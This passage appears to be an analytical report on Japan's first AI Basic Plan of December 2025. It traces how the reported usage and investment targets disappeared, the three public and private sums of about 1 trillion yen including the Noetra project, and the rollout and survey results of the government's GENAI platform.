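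Atsushi Okada pointed to that last gap on 5 December. He asked the government to work out how far current law can deal with deepfakes and where it falls short, and to explain this clearly to the public. He said work on sexual deepfakes of minors already had a timetable, but other kinds needed a policy too. Murakami wanted clear guidelines first, with changes to the law under study in parallel.

The plan to expand AISI was more concrete. The government intended to double the institute's staff of roughly 30 "immediately", according to Asia News Network. More staff would help it evaluate AI models, but evaluations do not catch people who use the models for fraud.

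The draft makes safety part of the case for higher use. It says the government must dispel people's anxiety about AI before they will try it and the cycle from use to development can begin. The reasons non-users gave in the ministry's survey suggest that this overstates the role of fear. But the draft contains little to reassure those who do worry about fraud or fakes.

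## What the Cabinet adopted and what became of the figures

The AI Strategic Headquarters met for ten minutes on 19 December 2025 and approved the plan and the guidelines as officials had drafted them. The Cabinet Office's minutes contain statements by the prime minister, twelve other ministers and a vice-minister. These are too long to read aloud in ten minutes, so ministers probably submitted at least some of them in writing. Officials had already made the important changes to the text in the two weeks before the meeting.

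### Takaichi's seven instructions

Takaichi told ministers that AI would determine Japan's national strength and that the time had come for a counter-offensive by government and business together. She then gave seven instructions:

1. Ministries were to make full use of GENAI, which more than 100,000 officials would be able to use from May 2026. By doing so they were to show the public the value of trustworthy AI.
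2. Onoda and Akazawa were to recruit people from every ministry, industry and universities for AISI, aiming for a staff of 200, as in Britain.
3. Akazawa was to work with companies on a Japanese general-purpose foundation model for robots and other physical AI, with industrial data at its core.
4. Ministries were to develop and introduce AI services that solve social problems, using the money in the latest economic package. The services were to help the regions and small companies grow, and Japan was to offer them abroad.
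5. Ministries were to work towards holding an international AI summit in Japan as early as possible.
6. Ministers were to urge the companies in their fields to invest in AI. In return, the government would spend more than 1 trillion yen on AI measures "for the time being", create a tax break for investment and enlarge the one for research.
7. Onoda was to start on the plan at once and expand it by the summer of 2026, adding investment targets, reforms of rules, training and a data strategy.

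The numbers in these instructions describe what the government would provide. Takaichi did not mention the share of the public that uses AI or a sum for private investment. The 1 trillion yen in the sixth instruction is public money, as Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reported. It is separate from the 1 trillion yen of private investment in press reports of the draft.

One participant, the vice-minister for transport, gave a target for results. The vice-minister said the ministry wanted at least 30 percent fewer people on construction sites by fiscal 2040 and productivity 1.5 times as high, partly with AI. This target measures the labour saved, whichever tools the builders use.

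### Three principles and four policies

The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. Under its three principles, ministries are to promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time, in keeping with principles for a human-centred AI society that the government adopted in 2019. They are also to be "agile", which means acting, checking the results and correcting course in short cycles. Finally, they are to combine domestic and foreign policy, for instance by selling abroad what Japan develops at home.

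The four policies contain the actual measures. The one on using AI begins with the government, which is to make AI part of its daily work and set an example by buying it carefully. It also covers AI in defence, policing, and fields such as medicine, nursing care, farming, shipbuilding and logistics. Ministries are to put their data into machine-readable form and review rules that hinder the use of AI.

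The policy on **creating AI** aims for a domestic supply of everything from data and chips to models and applications. It includes data centres, a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku, AI for scientific research, and better pay and living conditions to attract researchers from Japan and abroad.

To make AI trustworthy, the government plans to issue guidelines, study misuse, strengthen AISI and improve the police response to crimes involving AI. It also plans to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for AI governance that Japan has led.

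The last policy, on **working with AI**, deals with jobs, law and education. Officials are to study which work AI replaces and which it supports, pay for retraining, and consider who is liable when AI causes damage. The policy also covers what the plan calls "human capabilities", such as creativity and judgement.

The plan lists 15 specific measures under its first policy. They concern public offices, industries, researchers, start-ups, rules and data, and none is aimed at people's private use of AI. The closest the plan comes to a programme for ordinary citizens is a measure under the fourth policy to help everyone improve their AI literacy. The plan therefore has few measures for reaching a target like 80 percent of the public.

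### The missing figures

The figures of 50 percent, 80 percent and 1 trillion yen of private investment do not appear in the draft that the Cabinet Office published in early December, the Japanese text that the Headquarters approved on 19 December, the summary slides for that meeting or the English translation of the adopted plan. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office quoted long passages of the adopted plan in Japanese. They match the text of 19 December, including the sentence on private investment, so the Cabinet is very unlikely to have put the figures back in at the last moment.

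Jiji Press' story on the Cabinet decision, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), also leaves out the figures. It adds only that the government hoped to have an investment target by the following summer.

None of these papers explains what happened, but comparing the versions offers a clue. According to the press reports, the draft envisaged that all government employees would eventually use AI and that Japan would attract private investment. The published draft has neither a goal for all employees nor a phrase about attracting private money. The adopted text has both a goal of AI improving the work of all central government staff, including those in regional offices, and the phrase "actively attracting private investment", though it gives no sum.

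In these two places, the press copies seem to have been closer to the adopted plan than the published draft was. Officials probably had a fuller version in early December, which the reporters saw, and later took out the numbers but kept the wording. Or the figures may have come from a separate list of proposed indicators. In either case, the 80 percent goal comes from an unpublished draft, and the Cabinet does not appear to have adopted it.

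Objections to a simple usage target, raised at the expert panel's 4 November meeting, may have influenced the decision to leave the numbers out. According to the minutes, a senior Cabinet Office official promised there to study other countries' indicators and aim for "balanced" figures. Omitting the numbers was the easiest way to avoid an argument over which ones were balanced.

### Benchmarks without a list

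The published draft provided only for a follow-up. The adopted plan adds that, to bring about the Japan it describes, the government will set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor progress against them. The wording resembles a proposal by Yuko Harayama, who heads the Tokyo centre for international work on AI. She had asked the government to describe the situation it wanted in each area and then give a matching number.

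The sentence commits the government to very little, because it sets no deadline for choosing the benchmarks and leaves open what they should measure. The Headquarters also checks its own progress, so it could choose benchmarks that it expects to meet. The advantage of the open wording is that officials can still choose a better measure than the share of people who have ever tried AI.

The papers for the December meeting include no list of benchmarks, and neither does the long discussion paper that officials used to start revising the plan in April 2026. According to the discussion paper, the investment figures still depended on the government's growth strategy council. Members of a working group called for indicators, and one complained that nobody had worked out how much more Japan needed to invest. The paper records a suggestion that officials calculate this by looking at companies that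 already use AI well, estimating how productivity and GDP would change if every company reached the same level, and working back to the investment and AI use required.

When the expert panel met on 9 April, its members were still proposing measures. Yosuke Okada of ABEJA wanted AI to become established in 50 percent of Japan's companies, including small ones, and to cut the time they spend on their main tasks. He thought this could add 0.5 to 1.6 percent to real growth. The reported draft also used 50 percent, but of people rather than companies. Murakami, the head of AISI, asked for a "tree" of indicators linking each final goal to the smaller steps leading to it. Yamaguchi reported that use of generative AI was spreading but that the gaps between people of different income, education and region were growing, which a national average cannot show. The Cabinet Office's minutes do not record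 anyone replying that a list already existed.

The adopted plan's one numerical target concerns safety. The government is to double AISI's staff immediately, using the British AI Security Institute as its benchmark. According to a footnote, the British institute has more than 200 people and had an initial budget of 100 million pounds. Naoto Ikegai, a professor of law at Hitotsubashi University, had asked for this kind of target in November. Doubling would bring AISI to about 60 people, less than a third of the 200 in Takaichi's second instruction.

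In November the lawyer Atsushi Okada had also asked for clear timelines and responsibilities, whether or not the plan contained figures. The plan names the ministries in charge of each measure but gives hardly any dates.

### What else changed in the text

The table compares the published draft with the Japanese text that the Headquarters approved.

| Subject | Published draft, early December | Text of 19 December |
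|---|---|---|
| Use by the public | Encourage nearly all citizens to "try it first" | Same |
| Worries about jobs and the economy | On the list of risks | Same |
| Benchmarks | None | "Appropriate benchmarks" and monitoring |
| Private investment | Government and companies invest together | Also "actively attracting" private money |
| AISI | Drastic strengthening, no number | About twice the staff, immediately |
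| Officials' use of AI | Everyday use | Eventually all central staff, with senior officials leading |
| Property rights | Infringement is a risk | Same, with copyright as an example |
| Payment to content owners | Guidelines | "Promotion" of payment, an advice service and information |
| Revision of the plan | Every year for now | Same |

The English translation also omits two points that appear in both the draft and the Japanese text of 19 December. It refers to encouraging people "across all generations" to try AI but leaves out the reference to nearly all citizens, and it omits worries about employment and the economy from the risks. The translation is provisional and refers readers to the original for accuracy.

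The plan comes closest to the reported 80 percent in its reference to nearly all citizens. The Japanese phrase, *hotondo no kokumin*, is stronger than "most citizens" and could easily mean more than 80 percent. But the government commits only to spreading a willingness to try AI, and a failure to do so would be hard to prove.

The plan now provides for a mechanism to encourage managers and the most senior officials to use AI first, although it does not describe one. This new clause also has a parallel in the panel's November discussion, where Mori of Hakuhodo DY said that AI spreads through a company much faster once its leaders understand it, and described firms where young employees teach the executives.

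The draft called on the whole of society to try using AI, while the adopted text calls on it to use "trustworthy AI". That phrase also appears in the new subtitle, "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI". The communications ministry's usage rate does not distinguish trustworthy services from others, so it could not measure whether the public was following this advice.

The adopted plan is also harsher about Japan's position. The draft called investment in AI surprisingly small for the size of the economy. The adopted plan says that even countries with smaller economies have overtaken Japan, and that the gap is becoming more obvious every year. It also says that the slow introduction of AI has become a major obstacle to developing it. This strengthens the draft's argument about use and development, but the plan offers no new evidence for it.

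Some advice did not change the Japanese text, which kept the word "counter-offensive". Arisa Ema had asked the government to drop it because she thought people abroad could misunderstand it, and Harayama disliked it because it presented Japan as a country trying to catch up. The English translation uses "strategic offensive", which sounds no milder.

### The newspapers' objection

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association criticized the consultation most strongly. On 27 November 2025, the last day for comments, it submitted its opinion on the outlines of the plan and the guidelines. It called the comment period of less than a week extremely regrettable and questioned whether the government meant to respect the public's views at all.

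Its main concern was AI companies' use of news articles without permission. The association had repeatedly asked the companies to obtain licences but saw no improvement. It said some collect articles even from sites with technical barriers against this. AI-written answers in search engines also mean that fewer readers visit the newspapers' own sites. The association argued that publishers would then earn less from their articles and have less to spend on reporting, which would harm the public's right to know. The opinion gives no figures for lost readers or income, and the newspapers have an interest in being paid. A loss of income is still plausible, because publishers rely on visits to their sites to sell advertising and subscriptions.

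The association found the outline's basic policies unbalanced, with too much weight on using and developing AI. It wanted them to describe the risks properly and to include the protection of intellectual property. It also had several specific demands:

- The government should quickly prepare new legislation suited to generative AI.
- If the state builds datasets for AI, it should get the owners' permission and pay them.
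- Ministries buying AI should consider whether the developer has dealt properly with rights.
- Owners should be able to find out which of their data a company has used.

The adopted plan partly addresses the concern about copyright. It lists copyright among the risks and provides for an advice service on infringement by generative AI and clear public information on the subject. Another new item is a study of intellectual property rights in things people make with AI. The newspapers were probably not the only reason for these changes. The draft that officials published about a week after the association's letter still had the old wording, and Sadoshima, the panel member from the creative industries, had raised copyright on 4 November.

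The result on payment is mixed. The outline had promised guidelines on returning money to content owners, a point the association considered extremely important. The adopted text instead provides for the "promotion" of payment. Payment is now an aim in its own right, whereas before it was only an example of how to increase transparency. But it is much harder to establish whether a ministry has promoted payment enough than whether it has issued guidelines.

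The plan does not meet the other demands. It contains no commitment to a new copyright law, and its three principles and four basic policies still do not mention intellectual property. It calls for more and better Japanese-language data without requiring permission or payment. Ministries are to buy AI "appropriately", but the plan does not make purchases conditional on how a developer treats rights, and it gives rights holders no right to learn which data a company has used. The consultation on the second plan was not made longer either.

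## The 1 trillion yen of private investment

The 1 trillion yen in the draft was to come from companies. It is easy to confuse with two later sums of almost the same size, both of them public money. On 19 December 2025 Takaichi promised more than 1 trillion yen for AI. In July 2026 news outlets reported that the government would put about 6 billion dollars, or roughly 1 trillion yen, into an AI model from a company called Noetra.

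### Three sums of about 1 trillion yen

According to Jiji Press, the private investment in the draft was for research and development. Kyodo added in its Japanese story that the government wanted to attract the money by improving conditions for developers. Neither agency reported the period, whether the sum was a yearly amount or a total, or whether it included money companies would have invested anyway. The Cabinet adopted the plan without the figure, so nobody has committed to it.

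Jiji, Kyodo and TRT World all described the 1 trillion yen as investment that the government hoped to attract. None of them mentioned a pool of money or a manager for one, though some other accounts call it a "fund". That mistake may come from the government's real funds for AI. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 added public money to some of these, according to a Cabinet Office summary.

The 1 trillion yen that Prime Minister Takaichi promised was for AI measures in general. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, she wanted to make state support more predictable so that companies would find it easier to invest. She gave no end date, saying only "for the time being". A prime minister's promise matters, but the Diet must still approve the ministries' budgets each year.

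The supplementary budget already contained 438.0 billion yen for AI, compared with 165.3 billion a year earlier. Of this, 360.5 billion was for creating AI, 50.2 billion for using it, 24.0 billion for making it trustworthy and 3.3 billion for working alongside it. The total leaves out programmes whose AI share officials could not separate. Even so, more than 80 percent of it went to creating AI, although the government's strategy starts with use. Takaichi did not explain whether this money counted towards her 1 trillion yen.

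Two days after her promise, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (2025) reported that the government planned about 1 trillion yen of aid for domestic AI development over five years, with some 300 billion in fiscal 2026. The likely applicant was a new company due to start in the spring with investment from more than ten Japanese firms, including SoftBank. This aid is probably a large part of what Takaichi promised, so the two sums should not be added.

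The new company became Noetra. On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry announced 387.3 billion yen for Noetra's project, with more to follow after the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reported that the total could reach 1 trillion yen. The next day CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) put the total at around 6 billion dollars. TRT World had converted the draft's private investment into nearly 6.4 billion dollars, so the two sums look similar in dollars as well as in yen.

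| Sum | Who pays | For what | Period | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 trillion yen in the draft of December 2025 | Companies | AI research and development | None given | Absent from the adopted plan |
| More than 1 trillion yen, promised on 19 December 2025 | The state | AI measures in general | "For the time being" | Depends on yearly budgets |
| Up to 1 trillion yen (about 6 billion dollars), reported in mid-2026 | The state | The Noetra project | Fiscal 2026 to 2030 | 387.3 billion yen announced, the rest planned |

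### How the government attracts private money

Japanese companies have money to invest. Since the financial crisis, many have expanded abroad while their investment in Japan stayed flat, according to *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (Akimoto, 2025), a slide deck from the economy ministry's office for AI industry strategy. Japan's stock of buildings, machines and other lasting assets grew by 0.66 percent a year between 1995 and 2022, compared with 0.93 percent in Germany and 1.92 percent in the United States. To attract AI investment, the government has to make projects in Japan more profitable or less risky.

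**Tax relief** is the broadest tool. Takaichi promised two tax breaks in December. One is for investment and, according to the Cabinet Office's second plan, covers equipment that raises productivity. A company that buys such equipment pays less tax, so a project that was slightly too expensive may become worthwhile. The company chooses the project, so officials don't have to predict which ones will succeed. But tax relief does little for a start-up that makes no profit and owes little tax, and it rewards companies that would have bought the equipment anyway.

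The GENIAC programme subsidises **computing power** for developers. Training a large model requires thousands of processors for weeks or months, and most developers rent them. In the first round, from February to August 2024, the economy ministry paid half the rental costs of large companies and gave smaller ones a fixed grant. In later rounds it still paid half for large companies but paid two thirds for smaller ones, and it helped with the cost of preparing data. Over three rounds the programme supported 53 projects, including models for self-driving cars, drug discovery and simultaneous interpreting.

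At these rates, a company puts in one yen for each yen of aid if the state pays half, and half a yen if the state pays two thirds. Attracting 1 trillion yen of private money this way would cost the state between 1 and 2 trillion yen. The increase in private investment would be less than 1 trillion yen, because some developers would have trained their models without help.

In the first round, developers could use the aid only for Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the money went to American companies. The ministry later allowed any provider. GENIAC has continued since the plan, and officials held a briefing on 25 May 2026 about subsidies for models that control robots.

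**Economic-security support** helps pay for companies to build computing power in Japan. The ministry approves a company's plan for processors that many AI developers can rent, and contributes from a fund for economic security. SoftBank and Sakura Internet are among the companies expanding such services. By the end of March 2025, the approved projects had installed about 9.8 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), and Akimoto expected about 60 by March 2028. Akimoto argued that computers in Japan would respond faster, keep data safer and reduce payments abroad.

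The government can also act as the first customer. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) promises that the government will "create initial demand" by adopting AI early and reforming rules. A ministry's order gives a developer income and a customer it can cite to investors. Kiuchi, by then minister for growth strategy, told the AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December that he would consider using public procurement and deregulation to create this demand. The risk is that ministries buy a weaker product because it is Japanese.

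For data centres, the main obstacle is often electricity. Connecting a large site to the grid can take more than ten years, according to Akimoto, partly because grid companies build lines only after a customer applies. The government has therefore created a system of zones called **GX strategic regions**, after its "green transformation" programme to cut emissions. Local governments propose sites, and the state combines support for data centres with rule changes and advance planning of power lines. In November 2025 it was still collecting proposals and working out the details. A faster connection could be worth more to a large operator than a subsidy, which would not by itself shorten the wait.

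Several of these tools are part of a framework that the government set up before the AI plan, to provide more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. About 6 trillion is for subsidies and research contracts, and at least 4 trillion is for financial support, such as buying shares or guaranteeing loans. A guarantee can bring in a lot of private money with little public spending, because the state pays only if the borrower defaults, but taxpayers then bear the loss.

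Officials also hope that an AI summit in Japan would attract investors. In its July 2026 slides, the Cabinet Office gave India's February summit as an example. It said the Indian group Adani planned to invest 100 billion dollars in AI data centres by 2035, and Reliance 110 billion in data centres and AI. Companies often save such announcements for a summit, so the event itself may add little investment.

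### Japan beside other countries

The same slides put private AI investment in the United States at 285.9 billion dollars a year, about 24 times as much as in China. That implies roughly 12 billion dollars for China, although the Cabinet Office thinks the real amount is higher because of state funding. The slides give no figure for Japan.

Mori told the expert panel that China invests ten times as much as Japan and the United States a hundred times as much. With these newer figures, his ratio for China puts Japan at 1.2 billion dollars a year, and his ratio for the United States puts it at 2.9 billion. The lower estimate is more likely, because American investment has recently pulled far ahead and Mori spoke before the newer figures came out. Both estimates are rough. Such international comparisons also usually count only the money that investors put into AI companies, so they leave out what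 a manufacturer spends on AI in its own factories.

On these estimates, the 1 trillion yen in the draft equals two to five years of private AI investment in Japan, or about eight days of it in the United States. It would be a large increase for Japan if companies invested it within a year or two, but hardly any increase if they took five years.

Neither plan names the smaller economies that have overtaken Japan or gives their investment figures. According to the second plan, companies in Japan, including start-ups, were investing more in developing AI, but the gap with growing countries widened until 2025. Much of the problem seems not to be specific to AI. According to the economy ministry's figures, Japanese companies have held back on investment at home for decades.

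Data centres look more promising. The Cabinet Office uses an April 2025 forecast by the research company IDC Japan that spending on data centre construction will rise from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion yen in 2029. IDC published the forecast before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act and eight months before the Cabinet adopted the plan, so the predicted growth does not depend on either.

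If construction grows at an even rate, companies will spend about 1.1 trillion yen on data centres over 2025 and 2026. Cumulative spending above the 2024 level would pass 1 trillion yen in 2028. If the government counted data centre construction, it could have reached its 1 trillion yen target without attracting any additional investment. If it counted only research and development, as Jiji's wording suggests, the target would have been much harder to reach.

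### Projections to fiscal 2040

Takaichi had asked for investment targets by the summer of 2026. The second plan does contain figures, but only in a footnote, and the provisional English translation garbles them so that all three seem to be about semiconductors. The Japanese text gives the following amounts of public and private investment up to fiscal 2040:

| Field | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Vertical AI, built for one industry or field | 23.1 |
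| Physical AI, especially AI robots | 10.5 |
| Semiconductors at the core of "physical intelligent systems" | 68.0 |

The numbers come from a joint meeting on 24 June 2026 of two government councils, one on economic policy and one on growth strategy. The footnote presents them as assumptions. It does not divide them between the state and companies, so they cannot replace the draft's figure, which covers only private investment. The councils also expected faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gains without using more labour or capital.

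The three amounts total 101.6 trillion yen, two thirds of it for semiconductors. The two AI fields account for 33.6 trillion, or about 2.2 trillion a year if the period starts in fiscal 2026. That annual amount is several times the estimate of Japan's current private AI investment, but the comparison is rough because the projection includes public money and probably covers more kinds of spending. The 33.6 trillion yen is about 215 billion dollars over fifteen years, which is less than American investors put into AI in one year.

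It is hard to tell how officials expect to reach 1 trillion yen. The footnote gives amounts but not the calculation suggested in the April discussion paper, which would have estimated the investment needed for a given gain in productivity.

### Noetra and 10 million robots

Noetra is the biggest project to emerge since the plan. Stan (2026), in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, reports that its head, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run it. The company is to build a foundation model for robots and other physical AI. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body, leads the more exploratory research. The money comes through NEDO, the government agency that funds industrial technology.

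On 16 July 2026 Noetra announced that 44 companies and organisations had invested in it. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are its core members. The participants also include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, three large banks, and AI developers such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks.

The company wants to start with a model for language and reasoning in fiscal 2026. It plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio together by fiscal 2028, and is aiming for AI that understands space and the physical properties of things by fiscal 2030. At first it will use computers that others operate in Japan. In April 2027 it intends to start building its own data centre, which should open in June 2028 with about 27,500 Rubin processors from the American company Nvidia. State money will pay for the processors, according to *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), an article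 on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the Nikkei newspaper. Part of the aid for a domestic model will therefore go to Nvidia.

According to NEDO's outline of the project, the government wants to pay for a general model because Japan's specialised models currently build on foreign ones, which adds to the digital deficit and leaves their makers dependent on continued foreign supply. Another reason is that manufacturers want to use their factory data without giving it away. Noetra is to release the trained model within Japan during the project so that other companies can build on it.

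In the Cabinet Office's April 2026 discussion paper, a member of its working group on industry questioned this kind of spending, arguing that a foundation model's performance depends heavily on computing power and data, and that Japan was unlikely to beat countries with a lead of several years and far larger budgets. Noetra's aid averages about 1.2 billion dollars a year, less than half a percent of yearly private AI investment in the United States. The objection is strong for a general chatbot but weaker for factory robots, where good data is scarce and Japanese companies own some of it. Another member noted that physical AI had developed more slowly than language models because it is harder, and recommended backing several approaches at once.

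The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots working in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, CNA reported on 1 July. According to Akimoto's slides, Japan is expected to be short about 2 million workers that year, so the target is five robots for every missing worker. That ratio is plausible only if many of the robots are simple machines or do jobs that people would not otherwise do.

The 10.5 trillion yen projected for physical AI comes to about 1 million yen, or 6,700 dollars, for each of the 10 million robots. The cheapest humanoid robot in the Cabinet Office's slides, a Chinese model mainly for research, costs 13,400 dollars, and the most expensive costs 150,000. Many AI robots will not be humanoids, and prices should fall. But the projection also has to cover research and factories, so either robots must become very cheap or buyers will have to spend a lot of money that the projection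 does not include.

### How much the plan has achieved

The investment in Noetra is the clearest private commitment since December 2025. The company has not published how much its 44 investors put in, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the 1 trillion yen it covers.

The plan deserves little credit for the investment. In November 2025 Akimoto's slides already listed developing a domestic general-purpose model among the ministry's policies. Jiji reported the five-year aid and the planned company on 21 December, two days before the Cabinet adopted the plan. The group of investors later grew from more than ten to 44, but by then they knew that the state might provide up to 1 trillion yen, which is a more obvious reason to join than a plan with no budget of its own.

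The plan may still have helped. It made domestic AI a task for every minister, and at the meeting that approved it, Takaichi ordered work on a foundation model for robots and announced the tax breaks. A manufacturer deciding whether to share its data with Noetra for years could reasonably take this as a sign that government support would last.

The fairest test for other investment is to compare what companies spend with what they would have spent anyway. For data centres, IDC's forecast is a starting point. If construction follows the forecast, the plan has probably added nothing there. Only spending well above it would suggest that the tax breaks and zones are working, and even then the worldwide rush to build data centres could explain the increase. The government's papers contain no similar forecast for private research and development, which was the purpose of the 1 trillion yen.

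## Measures to raise use and to win public trust

To raise AI use, the government in 2026 put AI into ministries, town halls, companies and schools, and tried to convince people that it was safe. The rollout in its own offices moved quickly. The safety work was slower, and there is little evidence that it would bring in many new users.

### GENAI, the government's own platform

The Digital Agency, which leads the government's work on IT, built GENAI itself and opened it to its own staff of about 1,200 in May 2025. In the first three months, about 950 of them used it more than 65,000 times, or roughly 70 times each, according to the agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025). Most of them used its chat function. The agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026) counts 717 users of that function in the period, and 378 of the next most popular tool, which writes texts.

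Nineteen ministries and agencies joined a trial in January 2026, and a much larger one began in May. Takaichi had asked for more than 100,000 users from that month, and the Digital Agency said about 100,000 officials had access by 29 May. The defence, health and economy ministries were among those due to join from June, which would bring the total to about 180,000. In February the agency had planned only 130,000 accounts. It expects up to 280,000 users from fiscal 2027.

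The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 4.4 billion yen for the project, or about 24,000 yen for each official with access. The money also covers a help desk, training, new applications and collections of government documents that the AI can search. From fiscal 2027 each ministry has to pay for GENAI from its own budget, so each will have to decide whether it is worth the cost.

An official opens GENAI in a web browser and chooses from more than 40 applications. Some are general, such as chat, translation and transcription. Others do administrative work, including searching past government answers in the Diet, researching legal questions, sorting thousands of public comments by topic, and suggesting which parts of a document a ministry may withhold when answering a freedom-of-information request. Officials may enter information up to the middle of the government's three levels of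 confidentiality, though each ministry sets its own rules. The data stays in Japan, and contracts forbid the suppliers of the models to train on what officials type, according to the agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a slide deck from September.

In the spring the chat function ran on models from two American companies, Amazon and Anthropic. The agency had signed contracts with NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks to test a Japanese model from each, and planned to invite bids in November for models to buy from fiscal 2027. It wants to choose models on performance, regardless of their country of origin, and also to create demand for Japanese AI. These two aims will conflict if the Japanese models do worse in the tests.

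Some of the Digital Agency's earlier projects suggest where AI can save the most time. The agriculture ministry had to check more than 20 hypotheses against 8,095 replies to a survey of rice growers. The agency estimates that AI cut this from about two months' work for one person to three days. It also built a prototype for the police that filters posts on X recruiting people for crimes, which reduced the number officers had to read to about a third. Both tasks involved large amounts of text and a clear question, while most office work is less clearly defined.

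On 20 October the agency added AI agents, which can work through a job in dozens or hundreds of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Officials can write down how they do a task as a "skill" for an agent to follow. The agency plans a shared library so that other ministries can reuse these skills. This could preserve experienced officials' know-how, which is often lost when they change posts.

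### What officials do with it

Jiji Press' *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) reported that government employees saved 110 minutes a week on average by using GENAI. The figure comes from an online survey that the Digital Agency ran from 21 August to 18 September. It covers only the 3,078 respondents who used the platform at least once a week, fewer than half of the 6,439 who replied. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

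| Use of GENAI | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10% |
| Three or four times a week | 711 | 11% |
| Once or twice a week | 1,698 | 26% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21% |

Of the weekly users, 71.7 percent were satisfied and 54.4 percent said they saved at least an hour a week. Officials chose a range, such as one to three hours, rather than timing their work, and the agency used the middle of each range to calculate the average. The 8.4 percent who reported saving five hours or more account for almost two fifths of the total estimated time saved.

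Assuming everyone else saved nothing, the average for all respondents falls to about 52 minutes, or 2 percent of a 40-hour week. The average for the whole civil service may be lower still, because officials who like the platform were probably more willing to answer questions about it. The saving is respectable for a system that most ministries had used for only a few months, but it is far below the 17.2 percent cut in working hours that the Cabinet Office expects from AI, robots and self-driving vehicles together.

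The share of users in the survey also depends heavily on how use is defined. The communications ministry counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI as a user. By that standard, 74 percent of the respondents were users, close to the reported target of 80 percent for the public, but only 48 percent used it every week.

The agency asked the 3,361 officials who rarely or never used GENAI for their reasons. About 35 percent did not know how to use it, 30 percent regularly used another AI service, and 28 percent saw no need for it in their work. The second reason is understandable, since all 25 ministries and agencies were already using some form of generative AI by the end of 2025, 18 of them throughout the organisation, according to the agency's *各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026). Only 53 officials said that their superiors or organisation did not encourage GENAI, so the plan's mechanism for getting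 senior officials to use AI first addresses an obstacle that few staff reported.

About 31 percent of regular users reported inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 20 percent reported spending effort correcting or reworking the AI's output. Some worried that managers would give them the work of colleagues who could not or would not use AI. The agency promised tools that make answers easier to check and basic training for officials who rarely use the platform. It plans a second survey for around January 2027.

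Takaichi wanted GENAI to show the public the value of trustworthy AI, but citizens do not see officials using it. They might notice faster replies or clearer letters without knowing that AI had helped. The example is more likely to persuade other organisations than the public, because organisations can study how the ministries set up the system.

### Town halls and small companies

On 24 April 2026 the Digital Agency released part of GENAI as open-source software, which anyone may copy, change and use commercially for free. A city can install the code on its own cloud service, connect a language model and offer its staff a similar platform. The city saves the cost of writing the software but must still pay for the cloud and the model, and needs someone to run the system.

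The first release contained the basic web application and some of the AI tools. Version 2.0, due around February 2027, should add the agents and a kit for running models on the servers of the Japanese company Sakura Internet. The agency is not releasing its document collections, partly because of copyright, and does not promise to maintain the code permanently.

Local governments also do different work. A city deals with welfare, care for the elderly, local taxes, schools and disasters, so it has no use for a tool that drafts answers for the Diet. Many local systems run on a separate, restricted network, so connecting them to GENAI raises questions about security and responsibility for failures. The agency therefore wants companies to build services on the code and sell them to municipalities, and it explained its plans at an online briefing in August. This is probably the only realistic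 option for a small town without programmers. The town would then depend on a supplier, though open code makes it easier to switch to another.

The main measure for small companies is a set of economy ministry subsidies that pay part of the cost of introducing digital and AI software. The second plan, which the Cabinet Office published in July 2026, also lists direct help from advisers, regional business networks, and subsidies for larger growth investments. It calls for the local organisations that support small firms to learn more about AI. Neither plan sets a budget for this support or a target number of firms.

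The advice may matter as much as the subsidy. Even with a cheaper licence, the owner of a machine shop still has to work out which task to give to AI and how to convert twenty years of paper drawings into a form it can read. The subsidies also affect the public usage rate less than they affect the economy, since many employees will already have tried a chatbot at home.

### Schools and retraining

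The first plan provided for trials of AI in schools and promised to help all citizens improve their AI literacy. The second adds more training for teachers and calls for lessons without digital devices, so that pupils who rely on AI still learn what they should be able to do themselves.

The second plan describes five kinds of people the country needs, from researchers to specialists in AI governance. The most basic kind knows enough about AI to use it appropriately, a level the plan says "all citizens should strive for". This is a better goal than having tried a chatbot once, but officials would need a test or a detailed survey to measure how many people had reached it.

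The government supports retraining for individual adult workers. One aim is to create what it calls advanced essential workers, who use AI and other digital tools to earn more in jobs that society depends on. Retraining raises their earnings only if employers pay more for the new skills.

Japanese non-users of AI differ from American and German ones mainly in not knowing how to use it, which is a good reason to concentrate on teaching. In the communications ministry's survey for its 2026 white paper, 38.8 percent of people in Japan who had never used a text-generating service said they did not know how, compared with 32.9 percent in China, 18.5 percent in the United States and 16.5 percent in Germany. The proportion who saw no need for AI was slightly lower in Japan than in the United States or Germany.

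School programmes, however, reach young people, who need the least persuasion to use AI, and retraining is for people with jobs. Use is lowest among people in their sixties, and many older people are out of both school and work. The plans promise support for all citizens, but that measure describes programmes only for schools. Classes at community centres or help from grandchildren would probably raise the usage rate more than an extra hour of AI lessons in secondary schools.

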